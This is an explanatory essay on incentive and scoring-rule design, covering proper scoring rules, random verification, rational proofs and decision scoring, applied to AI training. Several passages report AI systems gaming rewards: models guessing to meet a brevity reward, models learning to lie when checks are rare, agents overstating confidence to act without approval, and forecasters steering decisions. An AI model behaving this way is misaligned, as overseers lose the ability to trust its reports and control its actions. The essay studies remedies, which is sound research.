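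One conjecture is that, beyond some level of ability, a system might gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it better. A second is that the principal might then be worse off with a more capable system. Both assume that evaluation never covers more as systems become more capable, and the argument for the ability threshold is incomplete.

### What the designer can do

The most obvious remedy is to measure more of what the patient wants. If she scores relevance as heavily as accuracy, the surgeon splits his effort evenly and she gets 1.41 again.

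Li and colleagues show that adding measures to a score can make results worse, even when each measure is reasonable. They trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. After this training, one model, Qwen3-4B, solved 63% of new problems in at least one of four attempts. When they added an equal reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the figure fell to 22%. The average answer was only nine tokens long because the model had learned to guess without working through the problem.

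The cause is the training method, which compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem every answer may be wrong, so their scores differ only because of length. The method also rescales the differences within each group, so in such a group a small reward for brevity has the same effect as a large one. Cutting the brevity reward to a tenth of the total still left the model at 21%.

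Li and colleagues got better results by rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct. The model solved 58% of the problems, with answers 44% shorter than those of the model trained only to be correct. A principal can use this method if she knows which measure matters most and can trust it. To find that measure, Li and colleagues trained the model briefly on each one alone and chose the one that changed the model least. This test chose correctness every time, though they warn that it may not always find what the principal values.

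Employers often add a manager's judgement to numerical measures. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993) that better numerical measures can make it worthwhile to rely more on judgement. Better measures make the working relationship more valuable, so the firm has less reason to endanger it by withholding a bonus an employee has earned.

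Another remedy is to weaken the incentive. If the patient gives accuracy only a quarter of its former weight in the score, the surgeon with *λ* = 0.8 delivers 1.34 instead of 1.18. If she abolishes the score, he delivers 1.41, because her aims are the only motive he has left. These figures assume that he works equally hard in every case, but people may do less when nobody rewards them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise suggest rewarding self-driving cars less for speed than would be feasible, so that speed doesn't crowd out considerate driving.

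Weakening the incentive doesn't change the behavior of an expert that cares only about its score, because halving every score doesn't change which action earns the most. The designer can instead restrict what the expert may do. Holmström and Milgrom found that employers should forbid more outside activities when they can't reward performance well, and used this result to explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies. Limits on an AI agent's tools could serve the same purpose.

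The principal can also separate the tasks. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, when two workers put in different amounts of effort, the employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one and the hardest to the other. She can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. But the other worker still needs a reason to do those tasks well, and some qualities, such as speed and care in the same piece of work, can't be split between workers.

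Separation is easier with AI systems, because a designer can run many copies of a model. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study a designer who gives each copy a different reward and combines the results, for example by asking each copy for references on a different topic and merging the lists. They prove that this can achieve results that no single reward could, but only if combining does at least one of three things: it produces something no copy could produce alone, it brings together qualities that were spread across the separate outputs, or it moves the result away from a limit that the copies had reached.

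Finally, the principal can grade the whole result. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes linear contracts, which set the score at a fixed share of the value she obtains. At a share of 100%, the expert has the same incentive as the franchisee who keeps the whole gain. If the expert is indifferent to effort, any positive share will lead it to choose the most valuable action.

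Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest something similar for a system that labels photographs on a social network. Its reward could depend on the size of the network, advertising revenue and bad publicity. Google's system once labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all such measures. A reward based on them could therefore have penalised the error even if nobody had foreseen it.

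A principal can grade the whole only if she can observe it. The patient would have to wait years to learn what the advice was worth to her. She could ask a person or another AI system to judge the whole report today, but the surgeon would then write whatever that judge found convincing.

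## Scoring reports that can be checked later or in part

The principal can score a report about something she will later observe by comparing it with what happened, however convincing it sounded. Suppose a patient has already decided to have laser surgery, and her surgeon tells her that she has a 20% chance of needing a second operation within a year. (Forecasts that could change her decision raise further problems.) After a year she will know whether she needed one, but not whether 20% was the right figure, because one in five patients with a true risk of 20% will need a second operation. She can still score the forecast with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the surgeon the highest score on average if he reports what he believes.

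### Why squaring the error rewards honesty

Some formulas that look sensible are not proper. Suppose a patient scores her surgeon's forecast of whether she will need a second operation as 1 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where a second operation counts as 1 and its absence as 0. A surgeon who believes the risk is 20% and says so has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If he says there is no risk, his expected score is 0.8. He therefore does best to report no risk for every patient whose risk he believes is below 50%.

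In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed deducting the square of the distance instead. If the surgeon believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, his expected score is

1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The deduction *p*(1 − *p*) comes from his uncertainty, and his report can't change it. The deduction (*q* − *p*)² comes from misreporting and is zero only if he reports *p*. If he believes the probability is 20%, reporting 0 lowers his expected score by 0.04, while reporting 15% lowers it by only 0.0025. The quadratic rule also works for shares, such as the share of a clinic's patients who will need a second operation, and he then does best to report the share he expects on average.

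Many other rules are proper. For instance, the logarithmic rule gives the expert the logarithm of the probability he assigned to what happened, so an expert who assigns an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens.

Under any proper rule, an honest expert's expected score is a convex function of their belief, meaning its graph never bends downwards. Each report fixes one score for each outcome, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the expert's belief. An honest expert is always on the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. Conversely, the designer can draw any convex curve and use its tangent at *q* to set the scores for reporting *q*, and the resulting rule will be proper. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) showed that one theorem of this kind covers both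 scoring rules and mechanisms that allocate goods.

They also settled an open question by showing that no scoring rule will get an expert to reveal the narrowest range that he thinks has, say, a 90% chance of containing the answer. A patient who wants a range can instead ask the expert for two figures, one that the expert thinks the answer has a 5% chance of falling below and one that he thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

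### Paying for research

A proper scoring rule also rewards research, because an honest expert's expected score is a convex function of their belief. Under the quadratic rule, the expected gain from research equals the variance of the beliefs the expert might end up with.

Suppose 20% is just the average risk for patients like this one. Studying a detailed scan would raise the surgeon's estimate to 50% for a quarter of such patients and lower it to 10% for the rest. If a perfect score pays $100, he expects $84 for reporting the average and $87 if he studies the scan first. If studying it takes $5 worth of his time, he won't do it, and he will honestly report 20%. The patient could double all the payments, which would raise his expected gain from studying the scan to $6, but she would then expect to pay about $174.

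Students who grade one another's work face the same temptation, since they can report the class average without reading anything. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2023) report in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* that the quadratic rule failed in practice to make student graders work hard enough. That failure led Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) to ask, in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, which proper rule gives the largest reward for research when scores must stay within fixed bounds. They assume the expert either does the research or doesn't.

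When the expert estimates a single number, the best rule depends only on whether his estimate is above or below the starting average. The surgeon, for example, could choose between two bets. Saying "higher than 20%" pays him $100 if the patient needs a second operation and nothing if she doesn't. Saying "lower" pays him $25 if she doesn't need one and nothing if she does. At exactly 20%, each bet is worth $20 on average, so he can expect more only by learning something.

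| | Quadratic rule | Higher-or-lower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pay without studying the scan | $84.00 | $20.00 |
| Expected pay after studying it | $87.00 | $29.38 |
| Gain from studying it | $3.00 | $9.38 |

The second rule pays three times as much for the research and costs the patient about a third as much overall. However, she learns only whether her risk is above or below 20%. If she wants the exact figure, she can mix in a little of the quadratic rule, which gives the surgeon a small incentive to report it exactly. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) applies the higher-or-lower rule to written reviews as well as numerical ones, and treats a report equal to the starting average as "I don't know".

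The difference between the two rules can be much larger. Li, Hartline and colleagues prove that when the best rule would reward research with a share *c* of the maximum score, the quadratic rule may give as little as *c*². If *c* is 5%, *c*² is 0.25%. The designer must know the starting average to use the best rule, but an estimate is enough. If her estimate is off by 0.01, the reward for research falls by at most 3% of the maximum score. If she has no idea of the average, no rule can guarantee more than a fixed multiple of what the quadratic rule guarantees.

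Scoring several questions separately can also remove most of the expert's incentive to work. Suppose the patient has ten yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and a day in the library would give the surgeon a one-in-ten chance of settling each one. If she pays $10 for each correct answer, he expects $50 from guessing and $55 after a day in the library. If she instead lets him choose one question and pays $100 for a correct answer, he still expects $50 from guessing. But the day in the library gives him a 65% chance of settling at least one question, which raises his expected pay by about $33. Li, Hartline and colleagues show that a rule of this kind always provides at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive.

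The surgeon may instead be able to decide how many questions to research. Hartline and colleagues first calculate the smallest maximum payment that gets him to research a single question with two equally likely answers. If the research costs him *c* and settles the question with probability *p*, that payment is 2*c*/*p*. He gets all of it for a correct answer, half for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. For research that costs $1 and succeeds one time in ten, the maximum is $20, so ten such questions scored separately need a budget of $200. If he has to decide at the start which questions to research and is scored on only one answer of his choice, a maximum of about $52 is enough to get him to research all ten.

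Two kinds of rule have been proposed for the general problem. A threshold rule gives the expert the full score if his reports do well enough, for example by getting a certain number of answers right, and nothing otherwise. This suits research that seldom succeeds. The other kind adds up the scores for the separate questions and keeps the total between a minimum and a maximum, which suits an expert who will probably succeed on many of them. Finding the best possible rule is computationally hard, but the better of these two always achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the best rule would. This guarantee also holds if the expert sees each result before deciding what to research next.

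All of this matters most when the expert has other uses for its effort. If it has none, an expert that cares only about its score will do research for any gain, however small. But an AI system with limited computation will do research only if it couldn't gain more by using that computation elsewhere.

### Checking a sample of reports

Some reports are about facts that the principal could establish now by spending time or money. A surgeon might tell a clinic that 95% of his operations succeeded, and the clinic could check this in an afternoon by going through his records, but it doesn't have to do so for every surgeon. Suppose that, compared with honesty, a false report gains him 10 if nobody checks it and loses him 100 if somebody does. If the clinic checks a share *r* of reports at random, he gains 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* on average by lying. This is negative once *r* exceeds 10/110, so checking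 just over 9% of reports deters him.

With limited penalties the clinic has to check far more often. Suppose scores must lie between 0 and 10, honesty earns 6, and an undetected lie earns 10. The clinic can't give a detected liar less than 0, so a liar expects 10(1 − *r*), which is more than 6 until *r* reaches 40%. If the clinic raised the score for honesty to 9, checking 10% of reports would be enough.

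An AI developer can set penalties of any size, at least in theory, so she could check reports very rarely. With a penalty of 10,000 for the same gain of 10, checking one report in a thousand is enough. But this calculation assumes the expert knows the odds of being checked. If a model learns them only from its own training, there is about a 61% chance that its first 500 false reports will all escape checking, and by then training may have taught it to lie.

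Robert Townsend began the economic study of costly checks in 1979 by modeling a lender who can't see how well a borrower's business has done. If the lender must decide in advance which reports to check, the best contract is an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the books only if the borrower says he can't pay it.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a principal who, unlike Townsend's lender, cannot use payments to reward or punish. She has one thing to give away, every candidate wants it, and only the candidates know how much she would benefit from choosing them. For example, if several surgeons want to perform an unusual operation, the clinic can name one as the favourite and set a threshold. If no other surgeon claims a value above the threshold, the clinic assigns the operation to the favourite without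 checking anyone. Otherwise it checks the surgeon who made the highest claim and assigns them the operation only if the claim is true.

*A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best. It also shows that the principal loses nothing by making honesty each candidate's best strategy whatever the others report, so she doesn't have to know what the candidates believe about one another.

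Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, considered a principal who discovers a false claim only after awarding the prize and can take back only part of its value. With many candidates, she should shortlist everyone whose claim is above a threshold, add some from below it, and draw the winner at random from the list. Weaker candidates then have a chance of winning honestly, and the strongest claim is no more likely to win than any other on the list. With few candidates, the highest claim wins, but she limits how high or low a claim can be.

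*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) works out how often to check each report when the principal wants to give every expert the grade they deserve. Its example is a home exam in which students mark themselves and the teacher can retest some of them in class. The grading rule must make honesty every student's best strategy whatever the others do, never give honest students less than they deserve, and never give anyone a grade below a fixed floor.

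The teacher sets a cutoff, say 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any student can have 0.6 without a check. If a student claims a higher grade *r*, the teacher checks the claim with probability (*r* − 0.6)/(*r* + *ξ*), where −*ξ* is the lowest grade she can give. Anyone caught lying gets that lowest grade. If it is 0, she checks 25% of claims to 0.8 and 40% of claims to 1, the same rate as in the clinic's case. A student who exaggerates then expects 0.6 on average, which any student can get without lying. If grades can go down to −1, she needs to check only 20% of claims to 1.

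The drawback is that students who deserve less than 0.6 still get 0.6. A lower cutoff reduces this grade inflation but requires more checks, and Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule meeting their requirements does better on both counts. For grades distributed like scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, a teacher who can't give negative grades could check 20% of students and keep the inflation below 5% of the grade on average. She doesn't need to know the distribution in advance, because she can set each student's cutoff from what the others report.

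### Rational proofs

In a *rational proof*, the principal combines a random check with a scoring rule to get the answer to a problem she couldn't solve herself. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) starts with a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. With 20 variables there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, assignments, and each further variable doubles the number. The principal can test any one assignment quickly, but she wants to know how many satisfy the formula.

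The procedure has three steps:

1. The expert reports the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.
2. The principal picks one assignment at random and tests it.
3. She divides the reported number by the total, treats the result as a forecast that the test would succeed, and scores it with the quadratic rule.

If 30% of the assignments satisfy the formula, an expert who knows this believes that a random test has a 30% chance of success. The rule rewards him for reporting his true belief, so he does best to report 30%. The principal trusts his answer because a false one would have lowered his expected score, even though she never verifies it and one test could not.

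Azar and Micali prove that one message from the expert is enough for every problem of this counting type. In a classical proof, the expert has to convince a sceptical checker, and under standard assumptions one message isn't enough for some of these problems. But if the expert and checker can exchange many messages, rational and classical proofs can solve the same problems.

The weakness is that the incentive to be exact can be tiny. If the expert's count for a formula with 20 variables is off by one, his forecast is off by 1/2²⁰, and he loses the square of that, or about 10⁻¹² of the maximum score. If the maximum score pays $1 million, the mistake costs him about a ten-thousandth of a cent. An expert who already knows the exact number still does best to report it, but one who has to work to find it has almost no reason to do more than make a good estimate.

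The principal can test about 10,000 random assignments herself, which would usually give her the share that satisfy the formula to within one percentage point, however many variables it has. She therefore needs the expert mainly when a small difference matters, for example when she wants to know whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula and the true share is close to half. A small error in the expert's report can then give her the wrong answer while barely lowering the expert's score.

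Asking several questions in a row weakens the incentive further. An expert might lie in his first answer if that changed the second question to one that let him earn more. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later rewards until their total is less than the smallest possible loss from lying in the first answer. If that loss is 10⁻¹², the reward for the second answer is about a trillionth of the first, and a miscount of one in the second answer reduces his reward by about 10⁻²⁴.

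In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) looked for rational proofs in which a wrong answer costs the expert a noticeable share of the budget. The larger the required loss, the fewer problems the principal can solve. Suppose she has very little memory and the expert must lose at least 1/*u* of the budget for a wrong answer. In one round of questioning, she can solve the problems that an ordinary computer could solve by sending roughly *u* questions at once to a machine that answers any question whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Even if *u* stays constant as the problem grows, these include many practical optimisation problems.

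An expert who works on many formulas has another way to cheat. He can score 0.75 every time by reporting that half of the assignments satisfy the formula, without looking at the formula. If the true share is 10%, the exact answer earns 0.91 on average, but when that answer takes an hour to find, he would earn far more by answering "half" all day. A principal who pays per answer therefore has to limit the number of answers he gives or use a different procedure. Campanelli and Datta's *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational* cites work by Campanelli and Gennaro on rational proofs that she can safely use many times.

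The test must also stay unpredictable until the expert has committed to an answer. Cryptographers often replace a checker's random choices with the output of a public hash function, a calculation whose results look random, so that the expert can send a complete proof without waiting for questions. Campanelli and Datta tried this with two well-known rational proofs and found that both lost their guarantee. Because anyone can compute the function, the expert can search for a false claim that the resulting tests won't expose. The expert also has to trust the principal to choose her tests fairly and pay what she owes. Campanelli and Datta suggest leaving both tasks to a smart contract, a program that runs on a shared network and makes the payment automatically.

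### When the checker makes mistakes

In the clinic's case with scores from 0 to 10, suppose each check has a 10% chance of clearing a liar and a 10% chance of wrongly failing an honest surgeon. An honest surgeon then expects a score of 6(1 − 0.1*r*) and a liar expects 10(1 − 0.9*r*), so the clinic has to check about 48% of reports instead of 40%. At that rate, nearly 5% of honest surgeons lose their whole score. If both error rates are 30%, the clinic has to check 77% of reports, and if both exceed 37.5%, even checking every report won't deter lying.

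When a forecast is scored against records that contain mistakes, the expert does best to forecast what the records will show. Suppose the patient's records are wrong 10% of the time about whether she needed a second operation. A surgeon who believes the risk is 20% does best to forecast 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. If the patient knows the error rate, she can work backwards from 26% to 20%. But because his forecasts now vary less with what he learns, the quadratic rule pays him only $1.92 instead of $3 for studying the scan. If the records are wrong more often for some patients than for others, and only the surgeon knows which, she can't recover his belief from his forecast.

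The home exam becomes much harder to run if students have good and bad days. An honest student may do worse in the retest than they deserve, so the teacher can't give the lowest grade to everyone whose result differs from their claim. Applying a proper scoring rule only to the students she checks doesn't help, because the others would still get whatever they claimed.

Meir and colleagues solve this by making the expected grade follow a scoring rule. The teacher checks each student with a probability equal to the grade *r* that the student claims. If she doesn't check, the student gets *r* + 1/4. If she does, the student gets twice the test result minus 3/4, whatever they claimed. For a student whose average result is *t*, the expected grade is

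(1 − *r*)(*r* + 1/4) + *r*(2*t* − 3/4) = 1/4 + *t*² − (*r* − *t*)².

Misreporting therefore lowers the expected score by the square of the error, as it does under Brier's rule. The teacher needs only a test that gives each student the right result on average, and she never has to decide whether anyone lied.

Under this rule, if abilities are spread evenly, the teacher checks half the students and gives grades that are too high by a twelfth of the full grade on average, and a student who fails the test gets −0.75. Other versions inflate grades less but need more checks or larger penalties. Meir and colleagues suspect that if negative grades are impossible, a teacher with a noisy test can't do better than a mixture of checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

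### When the outcome arrives too late

With a scoring rule, the expert has to wait for the score until the principal knows the outcome. Waiting reduces the value of every possible score in the same proportion, so it doesn't make lying more attractive, but it does make research less worthwhile. Suppose the surgeon is forecasting the patient's eyesight many years ahead, and studying the scan again raises his expected pay by $9.38. If each year of waiting makes a payment worth 5% less to him, that gain is worth $5.61 after ten years. After fifteen, it is worth $4.34, which is less than the $5 that studying the scan costs him today.

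Sometimes the principal never learns the outcome, for instance because the patient moves away. Li, Hartline and colleagues point out that the incentive for effort is proportional to the chance of learning the outcome. If that chance is 40%, the gain from studying the scan drops from $9.38 to $3.75. The patient could make up for this by multiplying the payments by 2.5, if she can afford to.

She could instead score the surgeon on an earlier sign, such as her eyesight after three months. He would then do best to forecast her eyesight at that point, and would have no reason to tell her if he expected it to get worse afterwards.

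The principal can also mix in questions she already knows the answers to. A patient could give the surgeon the scans of ten earlier patients along with her own, without saying which is hers, and score him only on the ten. If he can't tell which scan is hers, he has to study all eleven with equal care. A developer training an AI system can do the same with questions about past events. This works only if the expert can't recognise which questions are scored, and a model's training data may describe those past events.

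## Scoring advice that the principal acts on

The surgeon in the last section forecast the result of an operation that his patient had already decided to have. A forecast is often more useful before the decision, but it then affects which outcome the principal observes, so a proper scoring rule can reward bad advice.

Suppose the owner of a company can afford only one of two projects. An expert knows that project A would succeed with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.05. The owner asks him for both probabilities and chooses the project with the higher one. Once she knows whether it succeeded, she deducts the squared error of his forecast for that project from his score. She can't score his other forecast, because nobody will ever know whether the other project would have succeeded.

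If the expert is honest, the owner chooses A, and the expert's expected deduction is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If he says that A has no chance, she chooses B. He told the truth about B, so his expected deduction is only 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. His lie about A adds nothing to his deduction, but it lowers the owner's chance of success from 60% to 5%.

### Why the scoring rule rewards bad advice

An honest expert's expected deduction under Brier's rule is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. The deduction is highest when *p* is 0.5, and is the same for a project that is 95% likely to succeed as for one that is 95% likely to fail. The expert therefore wants the owner to choose the more predictable project, whether or not it is the better one.

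Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that when a principal always takes the option that looks best, no *symmetric* scoring rule gives a single expert a reliable incentive to be honest about that option. A rule is symmetric if it gives a forecast of failure that comes true the same score as an equally confident forecast of success that comes true. With two outcomes, the result follows from the shape of proper scoring rules. If every false report lowers the expected score, an honest expert's expected score is a strictly convex function of *p*, the probability of success. If the function is also symmetric around 0.5, it must decrease as *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, so the expert prefers a hopeless project to one with an even chance.

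Markets have the same problem. In 1999 Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts take turns revising a public forecast for each option. Each expert earns a score for improving on the previous forecast, and the market cancels the scores for options that nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

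If he only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and he can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for his correction. The company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of the 2/5 chance it could have had with wind.

### Choosing at random

The owner can remove the incentive to lie by sometimes choosing the project that looks worse. Suppose she chooses the project with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1%, and divides each deduction by the probability with which she chose that project. A deduction for the unlikely choice is then multiplied by 100, which exactly makes up for its rarity. On average, the expert loses the sum of the expected deductions for both forecasts, whichever project she favours. That sum is about 0.29 if he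 is honest and 0.65 if he says A has no chance.

Chen and colleagues prove that, to give experts a strict incentive to be honest about every option, the principal must give each option some chance of being chosen, including those that the forecasts show to be bad.

With these two projects, that lowers the owner's chance of success by only about half a percentage point. Other principals could lose much more. A patient can hardly promise a one-in-a-hundred chance of having an operation she doesn't need. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training an AI system as the expert requires very large amounts of data when the probabilities are very small. Limits on the score are another difficulty. If the owner can deduct at most $100, she needs the full $100 for the unlikely choice and can deduct only about $1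 for the usual one.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who care about their score but also want a particular decision. In the paper's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Wherever she holds the ceremony, the mayor will see whether it rains, so she can always score the forecast, and her only problem is that the forecaster has an interest in her choosing the hall.

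Suppose she moves the ceremony indoors if the forecast is at least 40%, and the forecaster gains $50 when she does. She pays him $100 minus $100 times his squared error. If he believes the chance of rain is 20%, forecasting 40% costs him $4 on average but gains him $50. She can prevent this by paying him an extra $50 whenever she chooses the park. He then gets the $50 either way, so only the scoring rule affects what he reports.

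This *compensation rule* is expensive, and the mayor has to know what the forecaster stands to gain. If he actually stands to gain $53, he still has a $3 incentive to steer her indoors. He will do so only if he thinks the chance of rain is between about 23% and 40%, because below 23% the exaggeration needed would cost him more than $3. Boutilier derives general limits on how far an expert will misreport and how much the principal can lose. The principal can tighten these limits by penalising errors more heavily near the point where her decision changes.

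AI agents can have a similar stake in a decision when they state how confident they are and may act without approval only if that confidence is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent whose reward combines a scoring rule for its stated confidence with a reward for tasks it gets permission to do. Let *w*₍C₎ be the weight on accurate confidence and *w*₍A₎ the weight on acting. Suppose the task is worth 1 and the chance of approval equals the stated confidence *r*. If the true chance of success is *p*, the agent maximises

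−*w*₍C₎(*r* − *p*)² + *w*₍A₎*r*,

so its best report is *p* + *w*₍A₎/(2*w*₍C₎). With weights of 1 and 0.04, it overstates its confidence by two percentage points.

A fixed threshold can lead to larger lies. If the principal approves every task with a stated confidence of at least 90%, the same agent will claim 90% whenever its true chance of success is between 70% and 90%. At 70%, the exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.2² = 0.04, which equals its gain from acting. Yet Lovén and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sharp threshold is the best approval rule for the principal.

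Researchers have concluded that an agent that can't do some tasks reliably can meet any two of these goals, but not all three: always choosing the most useful action, stating its confidence accurately and acting without approval. For example, it can be useful and accurate if it asks for permission when unsure. They tested this by having language models produce several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. All five of their predictions held across 540 configurations and in two further families of models. The experiment shows which answers the reward favours, but selecting among answers is not the same as training a model.

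They suggest two solutions, binding commitments and separate roles, both of which give up full autonomy. If the designer knew how much the agent gained from acting, she could also compensate it for asking permission, as the mayor compensates the forecaster.

### Scoring two experts against each other

Hudson gets around Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two experts. Each expert's score is the accuracy of their own forecast minus the average accuracy of the others' forecasts for the same option. The scores always add up to zero, so the experts as a group gain nothing from a predictable project.

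The principal also needs a rule for choosing when the experts disagree. In Hudson's main version, she considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option whose forecast is best. Suppose two experts advise the company owner about projects A and B:

- If both experts are honest, she chooses A and both score zero.
- If one says that A has no chance, she still chooses A because the other forecasts 60%. The liar expects to lose 0.36.
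- If both say that A has no chance, she chooses B and both score zero. But either could gain 0.36 by telling the truth about A, so this isn't an equilibrium.
- If both say that B has a 90% chance, she chooses B. Either could then correct the forecast for B and gain at the other's expense, so this isn't an equilibrium either.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes her best option and all the experts are honest about it, and that among symmetric rules only zero-sum scores can achieve this. The experts have no strict incentive to be honest about the options she rejects, but a large enough lie about one of these lets a rival improve its score. A developer who wants honest forecasts of several options can choose at random among them, and can leave out any she wouldn't be willing to take.

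Instead of ignoring the less favourable forecasts, the principal can average all the forecasts if she has exactly two experts and her preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three experts, averaging can fail. Suppose A would succeed 95% of the time and B 55% of the time, but all three experts say that A has no chance and forecast B correctly. One expert acting alone can raise the average for A to at most 33% and can't lower the average for B below 37%, so the principal still chooses B and no expert gains by telling the truth alone. Two experts could gain by correcting the forecast together, and Hudson shows that averaging works if groups of experts can coordinate in this way.

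The proofs also assume that every expert knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that both experts know B has a 70% chance of success, but only one knows that A has a 60% chance. The other believes A's chance is 30%. If both are honest, the owner chooses B and neither expert gains. But if the better-informed expert says that A has a 71% chance, the owner chooses A. That expert then expects to gain about 0.08, because his forecast for A is still much closer to the truth than his rival's. The owner's chance of success falls from 70% to 60%.

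Hudson leaves unequal information to future work, but experiments with small neural networks are encouraging. In a simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, networks trained only for accuracy learned to steer the principal towards predictable actions. Their forecasts across all actions improved at first but then became less accurate, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, the forecasts and the principal's results both kept improving, even when the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same network. Training these versions against each other also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and it worked faster than ending the reward for manipulation.

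### Paying a share of the value

With a symmetric rule, the principal doesn't have to say how good each outcome is. If she can value the outcomes, she needs only one expert and can pay him a fixed share of the value she obtains. This is the linear contract described earlier for grading the whole result. Suppose a successful project is worth $1 million to the owner and a failed one nothing. With a 1% share, the expert expects $6,000 if she chooses A and $500 if she chooses B, so he recommends A.

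The expert's share has to stay the same at every level of profit. Suppose one project earns $5 million for certain and another has a 40% chance of earning $10 million, or $4 million on average. An expert with a fixed share prefers the safe project, as does the owner if she cares about average profit. If his pay rose with the square of the profit, the safe project would be worth 25 units of pay to him and the gamble an average of 40, so he would recommend the gamble.

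A fixed share gives the expert no reason to forecast accurately, but the owner can learn his forecast by selling him shares. Suppose he reports a probability of success *q*, receives 2*q* shares that each pay 1 if the project succeeds, and pays *q*² for them. If the true probability is *p*, he expects to gain

2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The expert loses by misreporting under this rule, and unlike Brier's rule, it gives him a higher score when the project is better. He expects 0.36 from an honest forecast of A, but at most 0.0025 if he gets the owner to choose B.

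Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from marginal cases, every proper rule for scoring a recommendation and a forecast gives or sells the expert shares in the recommended project. The price can depend on how many shares he buys but not on which project he recommends. Such a rule can give him a strict incentive to report the project's expected value honestly, but not any other feature of its results. If it also rewarded him for predicting how widely profits might vary, for example, he would favour projects whose profits were easy to predict.

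With several experts, the principal also has to stop them from gaining points when her project does badly. By lowering the forecast in the solar example, the expert stood to gain 2/3 of a point if solar lost money and to lose 2/3 if it made a profit, so he wanted the company to choose a project he expected to fail.

### How large a share to pay

When an expert has to do research before giving advice, a small share may not cover his costs, while a large one gives away more than necessary. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out the best share for a principal who doesn't know what the experts could find out or what it would cost them.

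They judge a contract by the principal's *regret*, which is the first best minus what she gets after paying the experts. The first best is the value of the information minus the cost of the research. Value here means the gain over what she could expect without any advice. Suppose there is one expert, whose information would be worth 1 to her. He does the research only if his share covers the cost.

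| Cost of the research | First best | Regret with a 25% share | Regret with a 50% share | Regret with a 75% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Just over 0.5 | Just under 0.5 | Just under 0.5 | Just under 0.5 | Just under 0.25 |
| Worst possible cost | | Just under 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If the expert gets a half share and the research is free, the principal pays him 0.5 for research that she could have had for nothing. If the research costs 0.4, he does it and she keeps 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the first best. If it costs just over 0.5, he does no research and she falls nearly 0.5 short of the first best. For any share *α*, regret is *α* when the research is free and almost 1 − *α* when it costs slightly more than *α*. A half share minimizes the larger of these two regrets.

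No other contract has a lower worst case, even if it also rewards forecasts. To keep the worst case this low when the expected value is 1, the principal can't pay more than 0.5 on average, because the information might be free. She also can't pay less, because it might cost almost 0.5. So she must pay exactly 0.5 on average however the possible outcomes are spread around the expected value, and only a payment proportional to value does this.

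With *n* experts, the best contract gives each of them 1/(*n* + 1) of the value and leaves the principal the same share. Her worst-case regret is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the value of the information, which is two thirds with two experts and 90% with nine. Her regret is this high because she doesn't know which experts can find out anything useful, so she has to give every expert a large enough share in case he is the only one who can.

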